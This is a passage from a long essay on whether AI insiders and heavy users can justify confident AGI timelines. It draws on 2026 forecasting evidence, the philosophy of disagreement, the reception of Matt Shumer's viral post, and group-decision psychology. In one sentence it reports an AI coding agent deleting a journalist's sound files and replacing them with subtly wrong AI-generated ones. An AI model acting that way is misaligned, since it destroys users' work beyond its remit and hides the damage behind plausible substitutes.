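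It isn't clear how confident Anthropic was. Redwood Research compares three versions of the forecast. In a blog post, Anthropic wrote that it expected powerful AI by then. Its submission to the US government said only that such systems "could emerge as soon as" late 2026 or 2027, and Amodei's original essay added that they could take much longer. Greenblatt interpreted the forecast as a probability of about 50 per cent. Without an agreed number, Anthropic could claim success if powerful AI arrives on time, and otherwise say that it had only mentioned a possibility.

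To avoid waiting until 2027, Greenblatt estimated what would have to happen in 2026 if powerful AI was going to arrive in March 2027. AI would need to make research engineers at the company 1.8 times as productive by March 2026, almost three times as productive by June and five times by September. His own forecast for the end of 2026 was only about 1.75 times.

By April 2026 he expected faster progress. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he wrote that AI could often complete software jobs that would take a person months or years, if it could easily check its own work and the job didn't need new ideas. He had expected AI to manage jobs about four times as long on this kind of work as on METR's tests, but they seemed to be about 20 times as long. He raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15 per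 cent to just under 30.

Hands-on experience was part of the reason. Greenblatt had built a system for running agents on very large jobs, and on two software projects it did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. He also saw the agents make poor decisions and stop too early, which he counted as evidence for longer timelines. He isn't an insider, but he had used the public models more intensively than most users do.

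Later evidence suggests that 2026 went even faster than he had thought. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but its estimates of the new pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks.

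In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI alone is speeding up AI progress by a factor of about 1.7. In 2025 Greenblatt guessed that engineers might have to work ten times as fast to produce that speedup. If both numbers are right, engineers at Anthropic have already passed the fivefold gain that his timeline required for September. Both are rough, though, and METR mostly had evidence about well-defined tasks. Greenblatt was also too cautious about revenue. He expected AI companies to be earning about $100 billion a year by May 2027, and OpenAI and Anthropic reached that ten months early.

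Anthropic's leaders therefore seem to have had a better sense than Greenblatt of how fast 2026 would go, but they may still be wrong about powerful AI. In Epoch's November test, the best public models didn't meet the standard for any of its staff's tasks. For the leaders' forecast to come true, AI would have to improve enough within months to do most remote office jobs.

Anthropic's formal documents have been more cautious than its chief executive's interviews. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" another threshold, for AI dramatically speeding up progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating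 AI research right now*, thinks the company had already met it. An executive who exaggerates in an interview faces few consequences, but a company that admits a model has crossed a safety threshold may have to act. Insiders' incentives can therefore lead them to understate progress as well as exaggerate it.

### How surprising was the inside information?

Another way to estimate what insiders know is to see how much well-informed outsiders change their forecasts when some of it becomes public. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) added new methods and evidence to their forecasts, and their timelines became only slightly shorter. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50 per cent chance that before 2029 a company would have AI systems so good at research that it would rather fire all its human researchers than give up the AI.

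METR published its findings less than three months later, and the whole group then expected this to happen in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues called the amount of acceleration "very unexpected". They study AI progress full-time, so Anthropic's internal data must have contained something important that they couldn't work out from public sources.

However, they may have moved too far, as Tadepalli argues, and it will take at least a year to find out. METR writes that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. The Anthropic employees who have access to the data may therefore still misinterpret it.

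### What would a fair test look like?

Todd's scores come from a single period in which AI progress sped up, so his questions are far from independent. If ten people had each tossed a coin in early 2025 to decide whether to predict fast or slow progress on everything, about half would have got nearly every question right and looked like experts.

Some outsiders did very well by expecting fast progress. *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, was one of the most accurate forecasts Todd looked at, with events moving 70 to 90 per cent as fast as it described. Even this scenario underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. The scenario relied largely on public trends and an argument about AI research, and most of the company leaders in Todd's comparison could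 have done equally well with the same approach.

Companies can also affect the outcomes being forecast. Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified. The survey Epoch reviewed asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings, which OpenAI sets itself. One question had no answer because the company dropped the category. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has given March 2028 as an internal goal for automating AI research. An employee who predicts success may have useful knowledge of the company's plans and budget, but a plan can fail for reasons that nobody at the company has discovered yet.

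Some predictions are too vague to score. In September 2026, Amodei said he expected the capabilities of Anthropic's systems to be "quite scary" within six months to a year (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*), though many people would say they already are.

A company could measure the value of early access by giving a new model to randomly chosen employees, asking all employees the same precise forecasting questions, and comparing the accuracy of those with and without access. Both groups would work for the same company, own its shares and hold similar opinions about AI. The questions should be about things the company can't control, such as how a rival's next model will score on a test nobody has seen. The company could also ask outsiders who use public models heavily, and produce baseline forecasts with a simple formula that extends published trends.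 If the employees with access aren't more accurate than the formula, their experience isn't adding much to their forecasts.

The test should also separate knowledge from optimism. An optimist will predict rapid progress on everything, while someone with insight should be able to say which abilities will improve quickly and which won't. In early 2025, for example, that would have meant predicting that AI would soon solve famous math problems but still be poor at editing video in late 2026.

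The company would need to repeat the test for several years, preferably including one in which progress slowed, and ask about several time horizons. Early access will probably help most with predictions about the next few months. If that advantage disappears for predictions two years ahead, there is little reason to think early access helps anyone predict when AGI will arrive.

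## Is it reasonable to rely on evidence you cannot show to others?

Until a company runs a test like that, people whose work with AI has changed their timelines must decide for themselves how much to trust that experience. Philosophers have argued about this kind of decision for decades, mostly using examples from religion and philosophy.

Peter van Inwagen, in *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything on Insufficient Evidence?* (1996), asked how he could go on disagreeing with David Lewis, a philosopher he greatly admired. Van Inwagen believed that people cannot have free will if earlier events and the laws of nature settle everything they do. Lewis rejected this, although he already understood every argument van Inwagen could offer for it. Van Inwagen's best guess was that he had some philosophical insight that Lewis lacked, even though he had done all he could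 to communicate it. Of the four reasons why evidence about AI stays private, such an insight is closest to tacit knowledge.

His reasoning went roughly like this:

1. Lewis knows all my arguments and is at least as good at judging them as I am.
2. If those arguments were enough to justify my belief, they should have convinced Lewis.
3. They have not convinced him.
4. I am nevertheless justified in my belief.
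5. So I must have some further justification that Lewis lacks and that I cannot put into words.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Van Inwagen admitted he might be wrong about the insight, but he was confident that something must justify him, partly because he would otherwise have to give up every important philosophical belief he held. He thought the same was true of politics, where well-informed people still disagree about questions such as whether the death penalty deters crime. He made no such allowance for astrology, which he considered indefensible.

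In *Beware of Disagreeing with Lewis*, Robin Hanson thought that van Inwagen was simply biased. Someone who doubts the fourth step can use the first three to reach the opposite conclusion, that van Inwagen should have been less sure about free will. The argument therefore shows that people would need an insight to justify such confidence, but it can't show that they have one.

A reply on the same blog, *Reasonable Disagreement*, defends a weaker version of van Inwagen's claim. It suggests that each philosopher relies on something that feels like an insight, and that a mistaken insight can be impossible to tell from a real one. Both could then be reasonable, although at least one of them is wrong. This view is more charitable to Lewis, but it should worry anyone who relies on such a feeling.

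Heavy users of AI and sceptics may also disagree for more ordinary reasons. *Peer Idealization and Internal Examples in the Epistemology of Disagreement* (2020) objects that disputes between famous philosophers make it hard to notice the everyday mistakes colleagues make. Many such mistakes, such as using an outdated model or choosing a bad task, need to be ruled out before anyone appeals to insight.

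Van Inwagen later gave everyday examples of private evidence, which Whitaker (2020) quotes in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*. He sometimes knows that his wife is angry when nobody else does, and he can't explain how. Some people can sort newly hatched chicks by sex without being able to say what they see. Mathematicians are often sure that a theorem is true before they can prove it. But other people can check these judgments. A farmer can wait to see which chicks grow into hens, and the mathematicians often find a proof. Nobody has a record of confirmed judgments like these about free will or the date of AGI.

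Van Inwagen came to doubt his own suggestion. He disagreed with able philosophers about many things, and he couldn't believe that he had the insight every time. If the same quirk of his brain was responsible in each case, he was claiming to be cleverer than everyone else, and if it was a different quirk each time, he had been remarkably lucky. Whitaker answers that people need to claim private evidence only in the rare disputes where they have shared everything they can and the other person still disagrees. That answer doesn't help an AI user who tells every sceptic "you haven't seen what I've seen".

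People may also be able to describe the evidence later. Bögner, Meyer and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Peer Disagreement upon Sufficient Evidence*, point out that van Inwagen required only that a person can't put the evidence into words at the time. The nurses in Kahneman and Klein's example couldn't describe their evidence until researchers questioned them about particular babies.

### What if both sides have a private insight?

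Richard Feldman, in *Reasonable Religious Disagreements* (2007), began with a class he taught in which believers and atheists cheerfully agreed to disagree. He asked whether people who are about equally intelligent and well informed, and have discussed all their evidence, can reasonably reach opposite conclusions. One possible reply is that people can never share all their evidence. A believer may have had religious experiences, or may just have a strong sense that the arguments favour God, and an atheist may have an equally strong sense that they don't.

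Feldman replied with an imaginary case in which you and I are looking out of a window at a university lawn. We both have good eyesight and know each other to be honest. I seem to see the dean in the middle of the lawn, and you seem to see nobody there. Before we speak, each of us has a reasonable belief. Feldman thinks we should both suspend judgement once we have told each other what we see, because one of us is mistaken and neither has reason to think it is the other.

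In another of his examples, only one of two suspects, Lefty and Righty, can have committed a crime. One detective has strong evidence against Lefty and another has equally strong evidence against Righty. When they learn about each other's evidence, neither should remain convinced. A detective who stuck with her own suspect would be favouring her evidence just because she found it first.

Feldman says that private evidence counts on both sides, and that I need a reason to give mine more weight than yours. For two people who disagree about a timeline, the equivalent of suspending judgement would be to move their probabilities towards each other. The mathematician Robert Aumann had already proved a stricter result, that ideal reasoners who start from the same probabilities cannot knowingly disagree.

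Real people rarely have such evenly matched evidence. Nathan King, in *Religious Skepticism and Higher-Order Evidence*, imagines two friends, James and Ashoka, one training to be a Catholic priest and the other a Buddhist priest. They have explained all their arguments to each other, but they have had different spiritual experiences and learned from different teachers. So they don't have the same evidence, and they can't easily tell which of them is better at judging it. King concludes that Feldman's argument doesn't apply to most religious disputes. It doesn't apply to most disputes about AI either, since a programmer and a teacher who both use it daily will have seen very different things.

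However, King thinks James and Ashoka should also worry about small reasons to doubt their own reliability, which can add up to a serious problem. An AI company employee might own shares in the company, have mostly colleagues for friends, and remember the successes better than the failures. Each of these might justify only a slightly less confident forecast, but together they could justify a much less confident one, even if the employee never meets a sceptic.

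### Is evidence of evidence also evidence?

Feldman's argument depends on the principle that "evidence of evidence is evidence". If I learn that you have evidence for something, I have some evidence for it too, even if I never find out what yours is. People rely on this principle whenever they trust a doctor who has seen test results that they haven't. Philosophers have struggled to state it in a way that is both true and useful, even though it seems obviously right.

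Branden Fitelson, in *Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence*, used a playing card to show that a simple version of the principle that evidence of evidence is evidence is false. Suppose a friend has looked at a card drawn from a full pack, and you learn only that it is black. This doubles the chance that your friend saw the ace of spades, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26. Seeing the ace of spades would be conclusive evidence that the card is an ace. Yet the chance that it is an ace was 4 in 52 and is now 2 in 26, which is no change. Learning that the card is black doubles the chance of each black ace but rules out both red ones.

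Suppose programmers are thrilled with a new AI model. Their excitement makes it more likely that they have seen excellent coding, which is some evidence that AGI is close. But if the company achieved this by moving staff away from every other kind of work, AGI might be no closer than before.

Feldman did not accept that the card was a counterexample to his principle. The clue makes it more likely that your friend saw one particular ace, but no more likely that your friend saw an ace of some kind. He defended a version which says that if I have evidence that you have evidence for a claim, then I have some evidence for that claim. Juan Comesaña and Eyal Tal, in *Evidence of evidence is evidence (trivially)*, agreed that this was true but thought it trivial. As worded, it implies only that I have some evidence for the claim, which might have nothing to do with yours.

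*Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?* (Comesaña and Tal, 2015) also gives new counterexamples to a more important version of the principle, and suggests repairing it with an exception for hearers who know something that undermines the evidence. For instance, if a friend is amazed by a demonstration that you know the company staged, your friend has evidence that the product works and you don't. Moretti argues in *Tal and Comesaña on evidence of evidence* that even the repaired principle is false.

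William Roche, in *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, prefers a different condition, called screening off. Once you know whether the other person has the evidence, your reason for thinking they have it must not change how likely the claim is. A doctor's report of a test usually meets this condition, because once you have seen the result, the report adds nothing. The card example fails it, because even if you know that your friend didn't see the ace of spades, learning that the card is black still lowers the chance of an ace from 3 in 51 to 1 in 25.

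None of this justifies ignoring the other side's experience, because an honest report of evidence is ordinarily still evidence. But that principle doesn't determine how strong that evidence is, so it can't establish that two people's private experiences cancel out.

### Reasons to trust your own experience

People who keep their beliefs in the face of disagreement sometimes argue that their own experiences guide them directly, while other people's can guide them only indirectly, through descriptions. Helen De Cruz's *Religious Disagreement* attributes an argument of this kind to the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood. The difference helps to explain why a vivid experience can be strong evidence for the person who had it and weak evidence for everyone else. But the argument applies equally to both people at Feldman's window, so someone watching them still couldn't tell whether the dean was there.

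A better reason is that people know things about themselves that others don't. At the window, I know that I'm sober and not playing a joke, but I have to assume this about you. That difference would matter if you claimed something bizarre enough. In an example De Cruz borrows from Jennifer Lackey, a friend says that 2 + 2 = 5, and the sensible response is to worry about him. A heavy user may likewise know that she kept a record of her failed sessions, or that she expected the model to be useless before she tried it. Those are good reasons to trust her impressions, and they are easy to explain to other people, unlike the impressions themselves.

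She has to be careful how she explains the sceptic's mistake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religious Disagreement* describes two friends, equally reliable in the past, who split a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45. One of them can't reasonably say, "The answer is $43, so you must be bad at arithmetic today." The philosopher David Christensen concludes that we should judge the other person's reliability without using the reasoning in dispute.

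The rule may be too strict. In another example from the encyclopedia, a man joins a religion that teaches rich people are biased about spiritual matters, so he has a reason to discount a rich friend's opinion before hearing it. He isn't obviously wrong to do so, even though his reason comes from the disputed religion.

The restaurant example applies to the accusation that sceptics have a "skill issue". If a heavy user infers from a sceptic's poor results that the prompts were bad, she is reasoning like the friend with the bill. If she can tell which prompts will fail before seeing the results, she has an independent reason to trust her own experience more.

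Experience may also justify a belief before anyone has an argument for it. I don't need a theory of eyesight to be justified in believing that there is a lawn outside. Feldman quotes Gideon Rosen, who says that if cruelty still seems obviously wrong to me after I have met someone who admires it, I still have a reason to think it wrong. Feldman thought this mostly showed stubbornness. Whitaker is more sympathetic, and argues that the way things seem gives us some initial justification, which other evidence can outweigh. But he adds that in a long dispute between equals, each person may realise that everything would seem the same to them if they were wrong.

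### Religious experience

Philosophers of religion have made the most detailed case for treating private experience as evidence. De Cruz mentions a research centre that has collected over 6,000 reports of religious experiences since 1969. One describes a bright white light of unbelievable beauty. Richard Swinburne argued in *The Existence of God* (1979) that reports of such experiences count as evidence for everyone, including people who have never had one.

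Swinburne relied on two principles. The principle of credulity is that if something seems to someone to be present, it probably is, unless there is some special reason for doubt. He argued that without this principle we couldn't trust our ordinary senses either, because any argument that they are reliable would depend on things we had learned by using them. The principle of testimony is that other people's experiences are probably as they report them, again unless there is some special reason for doubt. Someone who hears a report needs the principle of testimony to conclude that the experience happened, and the principle of credulity to conclude that it was accurate.

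Readers who accept the first conclusion about AI users can easily forget that the second is separate. Someone who says a model left them "spooked" is probably telling the truth about that feeling.

Swinburne allowed several special reasons for doubt. The person or the conditions may be unreliable, as when someone has taken a hallucinogenic drug. Similar claims may have proved false in similar circumstances. There may be strong evidence that the thing wasn't there, or that something else caused the experience. METR's first trial gives a reason of the second kind to doubt developers' estimates of how much time AI saves them, at least on large projects they know well, but not to doubt their reports that the code ran.

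The philosopher Michael Martin objected that the principle of credulity should also work in reverse, so that if God seems absent to an atheist, God is probably absent. Swinburne replied that failing to see something is evidence against it only if you would have seen it had it been there. Someone who looks carefully round a small room and sees no chair has good evidence that there isn't one, but nobody knows where to look for God or whether he would choose to appear.

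A disappointing experience with AI is evidence that it lacks an ability only if the experience would have gone differently had the AI had that ability. A person who asks a free chatbot for holiday tips and comes away unimpressed has learned little about whether agents can do a week's programming, because the conversation would have gone much the same either way. Someone who gives the best available agent twenty real programming jobs and sees it fail at nearly all of them has relevant evidence.

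Religious experiences also conflict. A Christian may report meeting a personal God, which a Buddhist's experiences don't support. One response is to claim only what the reports have in common. The philosopher John Hick suggested that people in all the great religions encounter the same ultimate reality and interpret it through their own cultures. His theory is as disputed as the religions are, but this approach works better for AI, because heavy users who give very different dates for AGI often agree about what an agent did last week.

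Swinburne's first principle applies only to what seems to be present. It supports a user's belief that an agent fixed a bug, if the user watched it happen, but not a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2029. If using a model gives someone a strong feeling about the date, they still need an argument for the forecast.

### A dispute between a heavy user and a sceptic

Suppose that Anna, a programmer, has spent a year running AI agents all day. She thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually any remote job, will arrive before 2030. Her friend Ben, who edits long reports, puts the chance at 20 per cent. He has spent the year trying to get models to do his job, and they keep polishing sentences but fail to catch contradictions within a chapter. Anna and Ben spend an evening going through the published evidence and understand each other's arguments. Afterwards,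 Anna says Ben would agree with her if he had seen what she has seen, and Ben says the same to her.

Anna's and Ben's experiences are about different things. If they were equally good evidence about the same thing, Feldman's argument would imply that the two should meet at around 45 per cent. Anna has watched agents finish hundreds of programming jobs and Ben has watched none, so he should mostly take her word about programming, and she should mostly take his about editing. Once they have done this, they agree about what today's models can and can't do, but they still disagree about AGI.

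Anna could then ask how likely her year would have been if AGI were not coming before 2030. Suppose she puts the chance of such a year at 90 per cent if AGI is coming before then and 60 per cent if it isn't, since AI could get very good at programming while other work lagged behind. Her experience is then 1.5 times as likely in the first case as in the second. This figure is called the likelihood ratio, and she multiplies her starting odds by it. Someone who began the year at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, would end it at 27 per cent. To get from 20 to 70 per cent, she would need a ratio of more than nine.

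If Anna was already at 60 per cent when the year began, the same ratio raises her to 69. In that case, most of her disagreement with Ben predates the experience she thinks explains it. It probably comes from her views on a question such as whether AI will speed up AI research, and Ben can assess those views without running any agents.

Anna might insist that the ratio is nine or more. She may be right, but then sessions like hers would be very surprising if AGI were still decades away. She ought to be able to say which sessions, or at least pick them out of her logs. If she can say only that AGI feels close, she faces Whitaker's problem, because it might feel just as close if she were wrong.

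Ben should do the same calculation. He would expect a bad year of editing if AGI is far off. But he would also expect one if Patel is right that AI will become very good at AI research first and lose its other weaknesses later. So his experience may justify lowering his probability only slightly.

### Where the comparison with religion fails

Lewis had no way to acquire van Inwagen's insight, but Ben can pay a monthly fee to use the same agent as Anna. They can agree in advance on some jobs to give it and on what would count as success. De Cruz opens her book with Joseph Smith, who as a teenager was troubled by competing churches and went into the woods to ask God which was right. The visions that followed gave him more evidence, but nobody else could examine it, and he ended up founding another church. If Ben used the agent for a month, there would be a record that he and Anna could both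 read.

The subscription gives Ben access to Anna's model but not to her skill, and he would also need someone who can judge code. A month is enough to test whether an agent can do particular jobs, but it may be too short to test how much a practised user can get out of the agent. If Ben sees no benefit in that time, Swinburne's reply to Martin applies to him.

Anna can also check whether people with the same access agree with her. Thane Ruthenis, for example, would not have agreed in 2025. If many users as experienced as Anna now give AGI by 2030 a 10 per cent chance, her sessions can't fully explain why she gives it 70 per cent. She would need to know what she has noticed that they haven't, and she could no longer say that everyone who disagrees with her lacks the experience.

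Neither check is possible for an unreleased model, because Ben can't try it and an employee can compare impressions only with colleagues, who have the same incentives.

However, insiders could explain much of what they know, but it is secret. Feldman describes two people, Early and Late, who both hear a forecast of rain on the six o'clock news. Early goes to bed, while Late stays up and hears a new forecast of dry weather. The next morning they disagree, and both are reasonable. An employee who has seen the results of a new training run is like Late, except that a contract forbids sharing them. The symmetry argument gives such an employee no reason to back down if the sceptic has seen nothing comparable. METR's visit to Anthropic suggests that some of this evidence persuades outsiders who are allowed to see it.

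An employee who relies on a feeling about an unreleased model is in a weaker position than Late. Late could repeat the forecast if the contract allowed it, but this employee would have little to say even with permission to speak.

### What Anna can believe and what she can ask of Ben

Anna can be justified in believing something without first persuading Ben. If she has applied the same standard to his evidence as to hers, and looked for reasons to doubt herself, she can reasonably end up with a higher probability than his. She can also act on a belief she holds with little confidence. Feldman compares this to reaching a fork in the road with no idea which way is right. It makes sense to pick one without believing it is the right one. Anna might learn a new trade in case AGI arrives by 2030, even if she thought the chance was only 20 per cent.

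She can argue for her view in public too. Feldman thinks people may defend views that they aren't justified in believing, because doing so might help the search for truth. An employee who makes the best case for AGI in 2028 is doing something useful, as long as listeners don't mistake her argument for a report of how confident the evidence should make them.

But Anna can't demand that Ben share her confidence, because he has only her description of her year of sessions. He would be unreasonable to ignore an honest friend's description completely, especially when he could check part of it for a small fee. Still, he could reasonably take it into account and arrive at 25 per cent. How far he should move depends on what he knows about her reliability. This is a version of the problem Alvin Goldman studied of how a layperson should choose between experts.

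Anna owes other people more when they will be harmed if she is wrong. Van Inwagen took his title from the Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford, who told the story of a shipowner who talked himself into trusting an old and doubtful ship and let passengers sail without having it inspected. By the time it left, he sincerely believed it would come home safely, but the passengers drowned. If Anna asks her company to replace Ben's whole profession because of what she has seen, or if an insider asks a government to accept that a secret model is safe, the people affected are entitled to have the claim checked.

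## Why do reports of experience so rarely change minds in debate?

Anna and Ben are friends who had a whole evening to talk, but most people come across this kind of testimony in a stranger's post. Few such posts have reached as many people as "Something Big Is Happening", which Matt Shumer published on X on 10 February 2026. Shumer runs OthersideAI, a company that sells an AI writing tool. In the shorter version that Fortune ran the next day, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), he wrote that AI now did all the technical work of his job and that other people's jobs were next.

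*Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026), an interview with him reposted by QOSHE, reports that the post had 73 million views within two days by X's own count, which is not always reliable. A week later, Olson's *The AI panic ignores something important* (2026) put the figure at more than 80 million. X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, so the number of people who read all 4,783 words will be far lower.

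He told the interviewer that he had written the post for his parents, after a weekend at home trying to explain the newest models to them. They had no way of knowing whether to believe him. His readers didn't either, and they split predictably. The developer Manton Reece (2026), in *AI and taste*, found the post thought-provoking but doubted that it would convince any firm sceptic.

### A report and a forecast

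Shumer described an ordinary Monday on which he would tell an agent what app he wanted and roughly how it should look, leave his computer for four hours, and come back to a finished product. The agent wrote tens of thousands of lines of code, opened the app, clicked through it and fixed what didn't work. When he tested the result, it was "usually perfect". A couple of months earlier, he had still been guiding the AI and editing its work. In a passage that Reece quotes but Fortune's version omits, he added that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had "something that felt, for the first time, like judgment".

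He inferred from this that lawyers, accountants, doctors and designers were about to go through the same thing. He compared the moment to February 2020, just before the Covid lockdowns. People building AI had told him to expect this in one to five years, and he thought it would probably take less. His forecast was about jobs, but AI that could do all of that work would meet most definitions of AGI.

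The essay blurs the difference between reporting an experience and making a forecast. He wrote that people in tech were "not making predictions" but describing what had already happened in their own jobs "and warning you that you're next". That warning is a prediction, and his experience that Monday could not provide much evidence for it.

In the interview, he added that AI companies had concentrated on code, so programmers were about a year ahead of everyone else. He illustrated this with made-up numbers: if a model was at level 50 in code and 20 in law, the next might be at 100 and 50. His main evidence about law was second-hand, from the managing partner of a large firm who used AI for hours every day and told him that it became significantly more capable every couple of months.

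### Which replies addressed his evidence?

In *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers*, Fortune's AI editor, Kahn (2026), largely accepted that AI was automating programming but disputed that other work would follow. Kahn argued, much as Karpathy later did, that computers can check code, whereas there are "no compilers for law". OpenAI's GDPval benchmark seemed to support Shumer's essay, because the latest models with results had matched human experts on a wide range of professional tasks. But the experts who graded the work agreed with each other only 71 per cent of the time, and the automated grader's agreement rate was 66 per cent.

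Kahn concluded that an automated check might be wrong a third of the time, which most companies could not tolerate. But he was counting disagreement as error. By the same reasoning, human experts would be wrong almost as often, and companies rely on them anyway. His main point still holds without the figure.

Gary Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, focused on reliability, objecting that the essay gave no data on how often agents could build a complex app without errors. He also compared it with the experience of journalist Kelsey Piper, who is often optimistic about AI but had found Claude Code sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening. It once deleted sound files she had obtained for a reading app and replaced them with AI-generated ones that were all subtly wrong.

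A skilled programmer who saw a draft of Marcus's reply said that the essay matched his own experience, with a qualification. He said it was now possible to give an agent a description, leave it alone and "sometimes!" get the right answer. Marcus agreed that something had changed recently. He therefore published partial confirmation of the report he was criticising, which is better evidence for it than praise from another AI founder.

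Pavón, a lawyer who teaches AI law, replied to the claim about judgement in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*. He argued that it meant only that the model had made design decisions its user liked, which is "a subjective reaction, not an empirical finding". He was right, although a list of those decisions would have let other people judge them.

Reece was using the same model and also thought it was great. But he said that a good app takes him weeks or months of building ideas and throwing them out, because at the start he doesn't know what he wants. AI could make a version of the app by itself, but not the version he would end up with. The two developers disagreed about what the model could replace partly because they had different ideas of when an app is finished.

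Other critics responded to a claim about the economy. Weeks, in *Fact checking AI claims*, accepted that AI did Shumer's day's work ("That's real, for him") but said he was far from typical, and cited a survey in which 56 per cent of companies investing in AI saw no return. Olson called the essay "more testimony than evidence" and pointed to national productivity figures, which were within their usual range, and to METR's first trial. These are good reasons to doubt that millions of people would soon lose their jobs. But they provide little evidence of what the models could do, because the models METR had tested were by then a year old, and Shumer had written that the effects would take time to spread through the economy.

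Some people accepted the report but rejected nearly all the conclusions he drew from it. In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agreed that AI could do long, complex tasks at record speed. They thought this was wonderful news and that the essay would frighten people away from AI.

### Replies about his motives

Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* collected many replies to the essay that did not discuss its evidence. One journalist mocked a "guy who sells AI tools" for telling everyone to pay for AI tools. An editor called the essay "AI-generated word salad" from someone with a vested interest. Both could have written the same replies even if the essay had been entirely true.

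He did use AI to help write it. He told QOSHE's interviewer that he had the AI ask him dozens of questions, spent over an hour answering the first round, and used the AI to edit the text. This is relevant to judging the prose, but it isn't evidence about whether his agent finished the app.

However, motives matter when a claim rests on the speaker's word, as "usually perfect" does. Pavón wrote that a founder's company becomes more valuable when people feel urgency about AI, which "doesn't make him wrong" but is something readers should weigh. The founder's record matters for the same reason, and Marcus recalled that other people had been unable to reproduce the results the founder once claimed for his own model. Olson dismissed this sort of criticism as beside the point, which makes sense in a column about why markets react to stories. But readers judging whether "usually perfect" is accurate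 would want to know how accurately the founder had described his own model.

In *The "world" according to AI pushers*, Nahman describes reading the essay in bed, her chest tightening, before she learned of its writer's earlier claims. Those claims gave her a reason to be less sure of his account of his Monday, but no reason to think that law would be harder to automate than code, because that part of his argument did not depend on his honesty.

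One of his predictions was nearly specific enough to check. He wrote that if AI "even kind of works" on a task today, it will almost certainly do it near perfectly in six months. Nine months later, the best public models still fell short on all of Epoch's tasks, although nobody knows how many of those tasks AI could "kind of" do in February. Greenblatt's results with agents in April suggest that his account of programming has held up better.

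### What psychologists have found

Several well-known experiments suggest why testimony like this persuades so few people. None of them involved AI, and the participants were judging student politicians, historical dates, gambles and jam, so the results cannot confirm an explanation for the reaction to the essay.

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) describes an experiment in which groups of four students chose between three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while each rival had four of each. When every member had read all the facts, 83 per cent of the groups chose A. In other groups, each member saw all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones. Together, the members still had all the facts, and the researchers had warned them that the others might know something they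 didn't. Only 18 per cent of these groups chose A.

Stasser and Titus explain this partly by chance. If each person who knows a fact has a 50 per cent chance of mentioning it, a fact that all four members know will come up 94 per cent of the time, but one that only a single member knows will come up half the time. People also tend to mention facts that support the candidate they already prefer. In groups whose members had mostly been led to prefer the same rival, discussion raised that rival's support from 61 to 75 per cent. In all seven groups that chose A with incomplete information, at least two members had favoured A from the start.

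Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, found that even groups paid to choose correctly picked the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on facts that everyone knew beforehand, but only the amount they discussed of what not everyone knew affected the quality of their decisions. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, in *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups and found that teams that shared more information performed better.

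The argument about the essay followed a similar pattern. Critics mostly discussed what everyone could see, such as METR's graph, the comparison with Covid and the author's job. Only he had seen what his agent did that Monday, so nobody else could discuss it. But each of the students' facts fit in a sentence, while a heavy user may have thousands of sessions to convey. The students also had to reach a joint decision, and people arguing on X don't. For AI, the experiment perhaps most usefully suggests that a lone witness rarely persuades a group. A second user who independently reports the same thing, as the programmer did to Marcus, may be more persuasive than a longer essay by the first.

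People also give other people's opinions too little weight. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger asked participants when various historical events had happened, showed them someone else's estimates and let them revise their own. Participants moved towards the advice but gave more weight to their first answers. In experiments of this kind, people usually move about a third of the way, so someone who guesses 1850 and is told 1880 might settle on 1860. Averaging the two estimates would usually be more accurate.

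Yaniv and Kleinberger argue that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but can't see the adviser's. This probably applies even more strongly to AI than to questions about dates, because experienced users often can't state their reasons when asked. Anna will therefore undervalue Ben's year of editing, just as he undervalues her year of programming. But two people's opinions deserve equal weight only if both people are equally likely to be right. A reader who runs agents every day might reasonably move much less than a third of the way towards the opinion of a founder with something to sell.

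In the same experiments, advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one. If that holds for AI, a single exaggerated claim could reduce trust in an enthusiast more than several accurate ones would increase it.

Experience can also give people a different sense of the odds than reading about them would. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig and colleagues gave people several choices, including one between a certain gain of 3 and an 80 per cent chance of 4. Of the people who read these odds, 36 per cent took the gamble. Others had to learn the odds by clicking on two buttons that showed sample results, and 88 per cent of them took it.

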